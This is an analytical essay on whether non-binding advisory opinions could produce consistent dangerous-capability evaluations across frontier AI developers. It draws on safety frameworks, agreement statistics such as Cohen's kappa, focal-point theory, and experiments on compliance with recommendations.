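# Can Non-Binding Advisory Opinions Produce Consistent Evaluation of Dangerous AI Capabilities?

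## What a non-binding opinion is and what counts as consistency

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Suppose two companies have each promised to check whether a new model would give "significant help to a novice" who wants to make a biological weapon. One recruits biology undergraduates, gives half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and asks experts to grade the plans they write. The other gives the model a few hundred exam questions about laboratory work and compares its score with a graduate student's. Both report that they have kept the promise. Nobody has told them whether a biology undergraduate counts as a novice, what resources the novice would have without the model, or how much the model must improve a plan for its help to be significant.

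A central body could answer those questions in an advisory opinion, which is a published interpretation of a rule or method that its readers have no legal duty to follow. Guidelines and interpretive decisions also count if they are non-binding. An implementer is anyone who must apply the rule to real cases, whether a company, a national authority, a judge, a laboratory or an AI developer. Privacy regulators, accountants and judges have worked with such opinions for years, and most of the evidence on whether opinions lead separate implementers to the same practice comes from these fields.

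### What AI developers test and what they have promised

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, or cause it itself, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which lists the abilities the company watches for, the tests it will run and what it will do about the results. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these promises "if-then commitments."

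Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must halt further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic issued five versions of its own framework between February and July 2026. Unlike judges and accountants, AI developers mostly write the rules they apply, so an advisory body in this field would be interpreting texts that their owners can change.

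Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into bringing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. A model that refuses dangerous questions, or lacks the right supporting software, can look much weaker than it is. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, gives them the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may get out of the model later. Two testers can give the same model the same tasks and get different scores because one put more effort into elicitation.

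### Opinions, decisions, standards and rulings

In European Union law, recommendations and opinions have no binding force. *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)*, an encyclopedia entry (Max-EuP 2012), distinguishes the two mainly by who starts the process. A body usually issues a recommendation on its own initiative and an opinion at someone else's request. A decision binds whoever it addresses, and Arnull writes in *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review* that recommendations lack "the muscularity of the decision". A court ruling also binds, but it settles a dispute between particular parties, normally after the event, whereas a body can issue an opinion on a general question before a dispute arises. A standard lays down a rule or method, while an opinion interprets an existing one, though many standards are also voluntary.

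Few opinions rely on persuasion alone. Many have a binding fallback, meaning a power, held by the central body or by someone else, to compel an implementer who departs from the opinion. For example, the European Data Protection Board issues opinions to the EU's national privacy regulators, and EDPB's *Consistency Findings* explains that the Board may adopt a binding decision if a regulator fails to respect an opinion. A milder arrangement is comply or explain, a duty either to follow the guidance or to state publicly why not. In accounting, the opinion is often an agenda decision, in which a committee publishes its reasons for not changing a standard, often with its reading of how the standard applies.

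| Field | Who issues the guidance | Who applies it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | European Data Protection Board | National supervisory authorities | The Board can adopt a binding decision |
| International accounting | IFRS Interpretations Committee | Companies | Auditors and securities regulators can object to the accounts |
| US federal sentencing | US Sentencing Commission | Federal judges | Appeal courts can overturn an unreasonable sentence |
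| Technical testing | Standards bodies such as ISO | Laboratories and manufacturers | Usually nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| General-purpose AI in the EU | Independent experts, through a voluntary Code of Practice | AI developers | The European Commission enforces the AI Act |

The last column matters most. If privacy regulators follow the Board's opinions closely, that may be partly because they would otherwise face a binding decision, and AI developers outside the EU mostly face no comparable decision.

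### Meaning, method and verdict

"Consistent" evaluation can mean any of three things. Implementers agree on meaning when they understand the same words in the same way, on method when they carry out the same test or procedure, and on verdict when they reach the same conclusion about the same case.

AI developers already seem to agree to some extent on meaning. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among frameworks on a "non-expert uplift" threshold. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. But the wording varies between developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google's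 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which seems to be more about money and equipment than schooling.

The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in a separate threshold for novel weapons, gives the example of a baseline world with the best AI models of 2023. Because those models could already help a little, the same new model should look slightly less dangerous against that baseline.

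Even if an opinion cleared all of this up, agreement on method would not necessarily follow. The best illustration is a study that tried to specify the method. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a pre-release model for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It defined who counts as a non-expert, which for biology meant someone who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. This excluded biology graduates, who fit Anthropic's wording. The study split 527 participants into three groups. One wrote attack plans with only a search engine and revised them the next day with the model's help, one had only the search engine, and one had the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the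 model had helped with.

This design measures help with writing a plan from scratch separately from help with improving an existing plan. For at least one of the four weapon types, the two measures showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. So two laboratories could use exactly the same definition of "novice" and still reach contradictory findings if each ran a different half of this experiment.

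Evaluators who share a method can still reach different verdicts, because they must also decide what result counts as crossing the line. Gupta and colleagues applied several criteria to the same model. The first required experts to rate at least 10% of the sampled conversations as expert-level instruction. The model passed that mark for all four weapon types, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Another required plans written with the model to be materially better than those written with public tools alone, meaning a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the rating scale, both from scratch and in revision. Only the radiological plans met it. The same model would therefore have crossed the line for four weapon types if judged by quality of instruction, but for only one if judged by uplift. Gupta and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring all their criteria at once.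 That is sensible, but it is still a judgment, as is the 10% mark, which they set after discussion with their experts.

A fixed numerical rule would close much of this gap, if developers accepted one. At present they leave the final step to judgement. OpenAI treats test scores as indicative. An internal advisory group weighs all the evidence, and company leadership decides on its recommendations. Google warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic concedes that its flexible approach has a drawback, since one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

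*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an essay on its author's own website, starts from the same worry. It gives a hypothetical example in which one laboratory judges a model to be over a threshold while another clears a functionally similar one, and concludes that thresholds and tests need an enforceable framework. The example is believable given the numbers above, but it shows only a need for common tests. Experience in other fields can help settle whether those tests need to be compulsory.

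Laboratories can also reach the same conclusion with different methods and definitions. Two laboratories that use different tests and define a novice differently will still agree about a model that is very poor at biology. Because easy cases like this produce agreement whatever the method, they make it hard to tell how consistent the laboratories' evaluations are.

### Measuring agreement

Take two evaluators who each judge the same 100 models against one threshold.

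| | Evaluator B: below | Evaluator B: above |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator A: below** | 85 | 5 |
| **Evaluator A: above** | 5 | 5 |

The two evaluators give the same verdict on 90 models out of 100, so their raw agreement is 90%. However, each says "below" 90% of the time. Two people who did that at random would both say "below" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "above" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

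Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these evaluators got a bit less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. In the table, when one evaluator says "above", the other agrees only half the time, and an "above" verdict triggers safeguards. If the same 90% agreement had come from 45 shared "below" verdicts and 45 shared "above" verdicts, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* makes the same point for people planning reliability studies and recommends balancing the cases.

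Raw agreement overstates evaluators' consistency when models rarely cross the threshold. *Why kappa?* (2022), a blog post by a peer reviewer who had just found a manuscript relying on raw agreement, calls the mistake an "old chestnut". A companion page, *Chance corrected agreement* (2022), shows that as a trait becomes very rare, the raw agreement between purely random raters approaches 100% while kappa stays at zero. Two evaluators who each flagged one model in a hundred at random would agree about 98% of the time.

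Until recently, AI evaluation was close to this position. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that none of its models was capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If two evaluators say "below" for every model they see, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). Their record doesn't show whether they would agree on a hard case.

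Xie (2013) argues that kappa is not a reliable general measure, partly because it can be low even when two raters agree on nearly everything. For rare and dangerous events, that looks more like a strength than a weakness, but a single number doesn't show which kind of disagreement occurred. The safest practice is to publish all four counts so that readers can calculate whichever measures they prefer.

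### Consistent and correct

Developers can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and all be wrong. If they all follow the same opinion, run the same test and put the same modest effort into elicitation, they could all place a model below the threshold when a determined attacker who spends longer on it may find that it was above. Google acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing them. Developers can also all choose the wrong test. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that a model may score below the frontier on general intelligence tests and still be dangerous in a specific way. Laboratories that all relied on general scores would miss that danger.

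An advisory opinion could make mistakes in evaluation harder to notice. When laboratories use different methods, conflicting results are a sign that somebody has made a mistake, and a common method removes that sign. But a mistake in one published opinion is easier for outsiders to find, and to correct for everybody, than a dozen private mistakes. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the issuing body revises its opinions and whether anyone keeps running different tests.

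Evaluators mostly can't settle this by checking verdicts against what happened later, as they could in most fields. The attack plans in the study by Gupta and colleagues were never carried out, and the experts' estimates of success were projections. The team also expects that its rubrics and cut-offs will need recalibrating as models improve. A body that wrote those cut-offs into an opinion would have to reissue it after each recalibration, or every developer who followed it would be running an outdated test.

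## Why anyone would follow an opinion that cannot be enforced

An implementer with no legal duty to follow an opinion may still have good reasons to do so. Following it may be the easiest way to match what everyone else is doing, or the body that wrote it may know more about the question. Departing from it may look careless or provoke someone who has the power to punish. Real guidance often gives its readers several of these reasons at once, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show which one is responsible. This makes the result harder to copy in AI, because some of these reasons apply to AI developers much more than others do.

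### Matching what others do

The economist Thomas Schelling once asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called an answer like this a focal point. It stands out, so each person picks it because they expect the others to pick it too. A focal point doesn't have to be better than the alternatives. When Schelling asked people to name the same positive number as a partner, 40% said 1.

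McAdams (2000) argued in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* that a legal rule can become a focal point even if nobody enforces it. Suppose a country has no custom about which side of the road to drive on, and its government, which never enforces its proclamations, announces that drivers should keep left. Each driver now expects the others to keep left, so keeping left is the safe choice. Drivers don't have to respect the government or think left is better than right.

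A newspaper could have the same effect, but official announcements usually get more publicity and stand out more from other advice. If hundreds of people already recommend each of three measuring systems, one more recommendation changes nothing unless it stands out. An opinion on AI testing would have the same problem if several bodies published competing opinions.

All of this works only if the implementers want to agree. McAdams illustrates the point by comparing two stories about prisoners. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal that makes confessing the better choice whatever the other does. In McAdams's version, the prosecutor will free both prisoners if they give the same alibi and jail them if they don't. These prisoners have a coordination problem, because they want the same thing but must guess what the other will say. A published suggestion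 would solve their problem. It would not help the prisoners in the usual version, whose interests conflict, because each gains by ignoring the suggestion even when the other can be trusted to follow it.

Many real cases combine shared and conflicting interests. Suppose two people want to meet, but each prefers a different place. Meeting is worth 2 to the one who gets their preferred place and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth nothing. If each picks a place at random, with odds that give neither a reason to change, each gets 2/3 on average. If both follow a signal pointing to one place, each gets at least 1, so even the person who dislikes the choice does better. Laboratory experiments in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) give this idea some support, as messages from outsiders steered players whose interests conflicted.

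Ginsburg and McAdams (2004), in *Adjudicating in Anarchy*, extended the theory to disputes between countries, where no police enforce rulings. Vidigal, in *Adjudication and the International Order*, adds that a ruling can affect even a government that rejects it, because that government must now take into account how everyone else will behave.

Gulati, reviewing McAdams's later book on this theory, pointed out that the same stop signs work very differently in different countries, and that most drivers in Gulati's hometown in India do not seem to understand them. So the sign alone can't explain how drivers behave. Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, complained that game theory is good at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behavior but less good at showing that it must follow. Both objections seem logically right to me, but neither refutes the theory.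 They mean that a focal point explains how people could come to agree on an opinion, but we need evidence to tell whether they will.

### When an opinion contradicts existing practice

*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* acknowledges that researchers can rarely isolate a focal point outside the laboratory, but the division of the seabed comes close to a field test. Two neighboring countries can draw their boundary at an equal distance from both coasts, a method called equidistance, which a 1958 treaty made the default. In 1969 Germany opposed that method in a dispute with Denmark and the Netherlands, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, sided with Germany, holding that equidistance was not a general rule of customary law. The judgment bound only those three countries, so for every other country it worked much like an advisory opinion.

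Yildiz and Yüksel (2024), in *The defocalizing effect of international courts*, coded the methods for drawing boundaries that countries favored each year from 1960 to 2019, mostly from 1,341 UN documents. Among countries that had stated a preference, 76% favored equidistance in 1969, 63% in 1985 and 59% in 2007. No other method took over, so countries ended up more divided than before the court got involved. The court had first favored flexible "equitable principles", then switched in 1985 to adjusting an equidistant line, and in 2007 unexpectedly drew a boundary without considering equidistance at all.

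Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Governments were negotiating a new law of the sea in the 1970s, and the treaty they adopted in 1982 dropped equidistance as the default. But many of them cited the 1969 judgment in those negotiations, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the negotiations themselves. Seabed is also valuable, and every method of dividing it gives somebody more, so there are always supporters for a rival rule. A body advising AI developers runs a similar risk. If it rejects a test that most of them already use, or changes its mind every few years, it could make them less consistent than before.

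### Trusting that the body knows more

Someone who follows an opinion because it is probably right will follow it even if nobody else does. McAdams has a separate theory in which law changes behavior by revealing what lawmakers know about a risk. A government-backed body might know things about weapons programs that no company does, and it might have seen test results from many developers. But each developer probably knows far more than any outsider about how to get its own model to perform best. Developers therefore have more reason to trust an opinion about which biological tasks are dangerous than one about which prompts to use.

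Better information does not help if implementers rely on it too heavily. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modeled a large group of people who each want to choose the right number but also want to be close to everyone else's choice. Each person has a private estimate, x, and everyone sees the same public estimate, y. The public estimate has precision α and the private ones have precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The weight that people put on matching others is r, between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each person chooses:

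choice = [αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)]

If the public and private estimates are equally precise and implementers don't care about matching each other (r = 0), each estimate gets half the weight. If r is 0.75, the public estimate gets 80%, because everyone knows the others have seen it too and it is therefore the better guide to what they will choose. But if the public estimate is an opinion that sets a cut-off 10 points too high, everyone shares that error, so it doesn't average out as private errors do. The average choice is then 8 points too high when r is 0.75, compared with 5 when r is 0.

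The opinion still helps in this example, although overreliance wastes some of the benefit. If the variance of a private estimate is the unit, the average squared error is 1 without the opinion, 0.68 with it, and 0.5 if people use the opinion without caring about matching. With r at 0.75, the opinion leaves people worse off than having none only if their own information is more than twice as precise as the opinion. At any value of r, their own information must be more precise than the opinion for this to happen.

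Making an existing opinion slightly more accurate can also backfire, but only if private information is at least eight times as precise as the opinion. Svensson (2006) titled a comment on the paper *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con*, and given these thresholds, the title is fair for most fields. Elicitation may be an exception, since a developer could well know its own model more than twice as precisely as an outside body does.

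Morris and Shin also assume that matching others is a zero-sum contest with no value to society. Angeletos and Pavan separate what people privately gain from aligning their decisions from what society gains. Society does gain something from aligned AI testing, because outsiders can compare results, so Morris and Shin's model probably overstates the harm. Another warning applies better to AI testing: if everyone relies on the public estimate, private information is worth less, and people will gather less of it when doing so takes money or effort. Developers who could satisfy an opinion with a standard test might stop inventing their own tests.

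### Looking careful

Vidigal draws on legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, who settled most of their disputes without the law. Ellickson sorted the pressures that make people follow rules into five levels: a person's own guilt, retaliation by whoever they wronged, gossip and other reactions from the community, the rules of voluntary organizations, and government force. Only government force needs a binding rule. The ranchers treated calling in the authorities as one more sanction within their informal system.

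An opinion can make gossip more effective by giving outsiders a standard for judging conduct. Without an opinion, few outsiders can dispute a company's claim that its light testing is reasonable, but once there is one, a journalist can ask why the company didn't follow it. Comply-or-explain rules work the same way. *A Theory of Expressive International Law* (Geisinger and Stein, 2007) treats the desire for esteem as itself a motive for complying.

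Blandford (2011) observes in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* that because direct sanctions for breaking international law are so rare, the case for complying often rests on "a vague estimation" of reputational costs. The ICJ has the most encouraging record. The UN Security Council has never used its power to enforce the court's judgments, yet the court's president called compliance "nearly total" in 2018, as Webb reports in *Patience and Perseverance*. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) describe compliance as under growing pressure in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*.

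Even at its best, this record is weak evidence about advisory opinions, because the judgments are legally binding and governments that agree to go to court are often prepared to lose. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, argues that one reason countries comply is a real need for a definitive answer, and a government with that need would have followed almost any ruling.

A company that cared only about its reputation would also put less effort into the parts of an opinion that outsiders can't check. Anyone can see whether it used a recommended report format, but few people can tell how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities, because a weak attempt and a harmless model both produce a low score.

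### Fear of a penalty

A non-binding opinion can still lead to punishment if others carry it out. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police or sheriffs. According to McAdams, a plaintiff who won a case relied on relatives to enforce the judgment. The judgment made it easier to rally them and easier for the defendant's allies to stay out of the fight. *Courts as Coordinators*, a game-theoretic article on international courts, reaches a similar result for countries. In its model, rulings are not binding, but countries with no stake in a dispute help enforce them because they want the court to be useful to them later.

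This fear can influence behavior without anyone being punished. For example, the European Data Protection Board's power to adopt binding decisions may keep regulators compliant even when the Board doesn't use it.

### A simple model

The four reasons fit into one inequality. An implementer follows an opinion when:

g × s + p × F ≥ c

Here g is the gain from matching everyone else, s is the share of others that the implementer expects to follow, c is the extra burden of following, p is the chance that a departure brings a penalty, such as a damaged reputation, and F is the size of that penalty. Useful information in the opinion lowers c, because following the opinion then also brings the implementer closer to the right answer.

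Suppose g = 10, c = 6 and there is no penalty. An implementer who expects 80% of the others to follow the opinion gains 8 by matching them, which is more than 6, so they follow. An implementer who expects 50% to follow would gain only 5, so they don't. The tipping point is 60%. The same opinion can therefore be followed by everyone or by no one, depending on what implementers expect of each other, and either outcome sustains itself.

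If c rises to 15, nobody follows without a penalty, because matching the others is worth only 10 even if they all follow. A 10% chance of a penalty of 60 adds 6 to the left-hand side, which is just enough if an implementer expects 90% of the others to follow.

| Cost of following (c) | Expected penalty (p × F) | Share of others that must follow |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 60% |
| 6 | 6 | None |
| 15 | 0 | Nobody follows, whatever the share |
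| 15 | 6 | 90% |
| 15 | 15 | None |

The same modest penalty that keeps implementers following an opinion that is easy to follow leaves compliance with a demanding one fragile. Suppose the implementers are twelve AI developers, the number whose safety frameworks METR compared. If one stops following the demanding opinion, each of the others still has 10 of its 11 peers following it, or 91%, and continues to follow it too. If two stop, the share drops to 82%, and the rest do better by leaving as well.

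These numbers are invented, and the model is simplified. In the model, all implementers have the same costs and penalty, choose at the same time, follow completely or not at all, and care only about the average outcome. The gain from matching rises in proportion to the share who follow. The chance of a penalty, p, stays the same however many depart. That last assumption is doubtful, since a regulator can pursue one offender more easily than ten. If p falls as more implementers depart, a collapse becomes more likely.

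The least realistic assumption is that all implementers have equal costs. McAdams notes that even the rule about which side of the road to use doesn't suit everyone all the time, since some drivers briefly cross over to take a parking space. Suppose half the implementers have a cost of 3 and the other half a cost of 12, with g = 10 and no penalty. The first half follow the opinion and the second half never do, so compliance stays at 50%. A body that looked only at its followers would think its opinion had succeeded, when it had mostly found the implementers whose costs were low.

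### Report formats and expensive tests

Choosing a common report format is mostly a coordination problem for AI developers. Each company may prefer its own layout, but switching is easy, and a shared format lets a company answer the same questions once instead of many times. With the numbers from the case where switching is easy, each of twelve developers would adopt the format only if it expected at least seven of the other eleven to do so. A central body could arrange that without enforcement power by getting seven or eight companies to announce the change together.

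Definitions are harder to settle with a non-binding opinion. The baseline for measuring a novice's gain affects how dangerous a new model looks, so developers have a stake in the choice and may prefer different baselines. An opinion could still settle the matter if each company cared more about matching the others than about using its preferred baseline. It isn't obvious that they do, since they have managed with different baselines so far.

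Companies have a conflict of interest over how much effort to put into elicitation. More effort takes staff time and computing power, and it may reveal that the AI model has crossed a threshold, which can delay its release. A company that skips the work gets to market sooner, and its advantage is greatest when all its rivals do the work. The model above doesn't capture this advantage, because in it following an opinion always becomes more attractive as more companies follow it. In a race to release, the reverse may be true.

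Some developers, including OpenAI, put serious effort into elicitation without being required to. But when a company already does what an opinion recommends, that doesn't show that the opinion has influence. The hard case is an opinion that asks for two more weeks of testing than the company had planned.

The best reply is that outsiders may offset the cost of those two weeks. After an accident, a court might treat a published opinion as evidence of what a careful company would have done. An insurer might charge less to a developer that follows the opinion, and banks, hospitals and governments might write it into their contracts. None of this needs a regulator. In the expensive case above, if insurers and customers made following worth an extra 7, the net cost would fall from 15 to 8, which is less than the 10 a company gains by matching everyone else. The conflict of interest would then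 become a coordination problem with a tipping point of 80%. *Courts as Coordinators* supports the general idea, since the outsiders in its model punish departures for reasons of their own.

The reply is plausible for ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that costs its buyers money, but weaker for the harms that dangerous-capability evaluations address. The victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly not be customers, so customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent one. The damage could also far exceed what the company and its insurer could pay, and a company has little reason to fear the part of a claim it could never pay. Liability might even discourage testing, if lawyers worry that a thorough test would leave written proof that the company knew of a danger.

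Insurers and customers also need to be able to tell a strict test from a lax one, which they usually can't do from a score. Someone would have to inspect the prompts, tools and hours that went into the test, and a non-binding opinion doesn't require the developer to allow that.

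## Laboratory experiments on recommendations and guidance

In a laboratory, researchers can remove penalties, reputations and insurers and see whether a recommendation alone still changes what people do. Economists and legal scholars have mostly done this with simple games played for a few dollars, with advice like "choose B". Such advice needs no interpretation, so the games only test whether people follow it. Accounting researchers have instead studied interpretation, by giving people a written standard and an ambiguous transaction and asking how to report it.

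### Advice that is good or bad for everyone

Advice is most likely to work when all the players prefer the same outcome but are afraid to aim for it. In a stag hunt, each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays more, but only if the others choose it too. In *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, most players missed the better outcome without a recommendation, and most reached it with one. But *How effective is advice from interested parties?* (Kuang, Weber and Dana, 2007) describes two earlier experiments in which fewer than half the players followed advice to take a cooperative but risky option.

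Researchers have also recommended outcomes that were plainly worse for everyone. In *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), players had to match each other's choices, and the experimenter suggested an option that paid both of them less than another option. According to Kuang and colleagues, 48% followed the suggestion. *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play* (Brandts and Macleod, 1995) used a different game, and 31% followed a suggestion of the same kind.

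Kuang and colleagues repeated the test with a simple game. Two players each chose a, b or c. Each got 6 points if both chose a, 5 if both chose b, 4 if both chose c, and nothing if they chose differently. A point was worth 50 cents. Without advice, all 20 players chose a. When the experimenter advised b, 9 of 18 chose it.

The advice made players' choices much less consistent, even though it partly succeeded in getting them to follow it. Any two players would have matched without advice, but two picked at random would have matched only 47% of the time with it. Something similar happened to seabed boundaries after the 1969 judgment. An opinion that recommends a slightly worse method than the one everybody already uses could split its readers evenly between the two. The 50% rate of following the advice may be a bit high, since the experimenter also told players that following it could help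 them match, and some may have wanted to please the experimenter.

Brandts and Macleod found that players did not follow suggestions to play imperfect equilibria, which expose them to a pointless risk. Suppose two people each get $1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone, but it is imperfect because choosing A can only help. Players were also influenced by what they would get if the other person ignored the suggestion. People are therefore less likely to follow advice that is safe only when everyone else follows it.

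### Advice that favors one side

Many real disputes have a winner and a loser. McAdams and Nadler modeled them with a hawk-dove game, in which two players claim the same prize and each must insist or yield. A player who insists against one who yields gets $2, and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each gets $1, and if both insist, each loses $1. The participants were 103 undergraduates, eight of whom only gave recommendations. The rest played about nine rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. Before each round, some groups saw a message recommending which player should insist and which should yield, and were told in the instructions that they could ignore it.

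Without a message, 51% of players' choices matched what a message would have recommended, which is about what chance would produce. When a spinner picked the recommendation in front of everyone, 65% of players followed it. When a student made the recommendation, 74% followed it if the experimenters had drawn that student at random, and 76% if the student had done best on a quiz about a recent election. The message had about the same effect whether it recommended yielding or insisting, even though a player who yields to someone who insists earns nothing. Afterwards, players rated partners who had followed the message as fairer than partners who hadn't, so even an arbitrary recommendation quickly became a standard for judging other people.

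These rates are less impressive as a measure of consistency, because if 76% of players follow a message and partners choose independently, both partners follow it only about 58% of the time. McAdams and Nadler ran only two sessions of each kind, so one unusual group of students could have noticeably changed a result.

Whether people follow a recommendation that favors someone else depends heavily on how much they give up. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, had 288 participants, mostly students in Istanbul, play a game in which partners earned money only if they chose different options, one of which paid more. A computer recommended who should take which. Between 87% and 94% of the players it favored followed the recommendation. Among the other players, the rate ranged from 41% to 84%, depending on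 the payoffs.

The last two columns below show an unfavored player's expected payoff from following or disobeying the recommendation, given how often favored players followed it. In the game that paid 10 and 1 Turkish lira, for example, 87% of favored players followed the recommendation. An unfavored player who also followed it would get 1 lira 87% of the time, or 0.87 lira on average. One who disobeyed would get 10 lira the other 13% of the time, or 1.30 lira on average.

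| Larger payoff | Smaller payoff | Unfavored players who followed | Average gain from following | Average gain from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 41% | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 47% | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 1 | 58% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 4 | 67% | 3.78 | 0.56 |
| 13 | 7 | 79% | 6.09 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 7 | 84% | 6.42 | 0.83 |

Anbarcı and colleagues attribute the disobedience to a dislike of unequal payoffs: some people would rather both get nothing than take 1 while the other person takes 13. That may be right, but in the top two rows disobeying also had the higher expected payoff. The third row is better evidence for their explanation, because 42% of players disobeyed even though following had the higher expected payoff. Whatever the reason, players followed the recommendation most often when the unfavored player still got a worthwhile payoff.

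McAdams and Nadler's follow-up, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, compared people who had some reason to coordinate, as all of these players did, with people who had none. It asked 361 people to imagine a dispute over a stolen cat that someone else had bought in good faith. In one version, if both owners insisted on keeping the cat, it would disappear and might be destroyed, so each would rather give in than have both insist. In the other, the cat would go to a responsible owner far away, and insisting was the better choice whatever the other person did. Some participants also read that under an old court case the cat would go to the other owner, but that no court or police officer would enforce it.

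The unenforced law cut the share who insisted from 44% to 27% when the cat was at risk, but only from 66% to 64% when it was safe. The difference between those two effects was not statistically significant. A second experiment, in which 92 law students negotiated an imaginary contract, gave a firmer result. A legal default that either side could reject cut the share who insisted from 72% to 42% when both sides preferred any contract to none, but only from 90% to 78% when each preferred no deal to the other's terms.

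People who believed they were in the right were influenced least. In the cat dispute, the law had almost no effect on the 97 participants who said they had made the choice they thought was deserved, even when insisting put the cat in danger. A developer convinced that its own test is better than the recommended one might behave the same way.

*Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) tested advice in a game where each member of a group does best by keeping their money, but the group does best if everyone contributes. A non-binding message could help, but groups of four had difficulty reaching the outcome that was best for all of them. Extra weeks of testing before a release resemble contributions in this game if rivals gain by skipping them, and there are more than four leading AI developers.

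### Who gives the advice

Kuang and colleagues also ran a version of their game with a third player, who made no choice but earned 5 points if the other two both chose b. Even without advice, 61% chose b, apparently to be fair to the third player. When the third player advised b, only 63% chose it. When the same advice came from an outside student with nothing at stake, 81% followed it, and the share of pairs who both chose b rose from about a third to three quarters. The groups had only 18 to 32 players, and the differences barely reached significance on a lenient test. Still, the result is a reason not to let a company write an opinion that recommends a test it sells, or let one developer make its own method the standard.

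Letting people vote on a rule may also increase compliance. McAdams and Nadler describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which groups of three could contribute to a common pot, with a fine for not contributing that was too small to make contributing worthwhile. Contributions were three times higher when the group had voted for the fine than when the experimenters imposed it or there was no fine. Participants probably took a vote for the fine as a sign that the voter intended to contribute. If so, a body should get more compliance by having developers publicly endorse an opinion before it takes effect than by simply publishing it.

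### Worked examples

Accounting standards often include examples, and readers rely on them heavily. An affirmative example describes a transaction that qualifies for a certain treatment, and a counterexample describes one that doesn't. In *Accounting Standards, Implementation Guidance, and Example-Based Reasoning*, Clor-Proell and Nelson (2007) predicted that readers would tend to give their own case the same treatment as the example. Two experiments, the first with business students, supported the prediction. Participants judged whether an item belonged in a company's income statement.

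This tendency can increase agreement on verdicts without making them better. If readers split evenly between two verdicts on an ambiguous case, two readers picked at random will agree half the time. If an example leads 80% of readers to choose its verdict, two will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whether or not that verdict suits the case.

Giving examples on both sides of the line may not remove the bias. Clor-Proell and Nelson found that practitioners who got both an affirmative example and a counterexample responded as if they had seen only the affirmative one. Including both is still good practice, because a counterexample at least shows outsiders where the line is.

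Telling readers which facts matter most helps somewhat. In an experiment in *Fact-Weighting Guidance and the Biasing Effect of Examples in Accounting Standards*, participants shifted their judgments in the direction the guidance indicated, but they still gave too much weight to facts that resembled the standard's example. Capps, Koonce and White (2017) address the same problem in *Example-Based Reasoning and Fact-Weighting Guidance in Accounting Standards* and note that examples are common in accounting standards.

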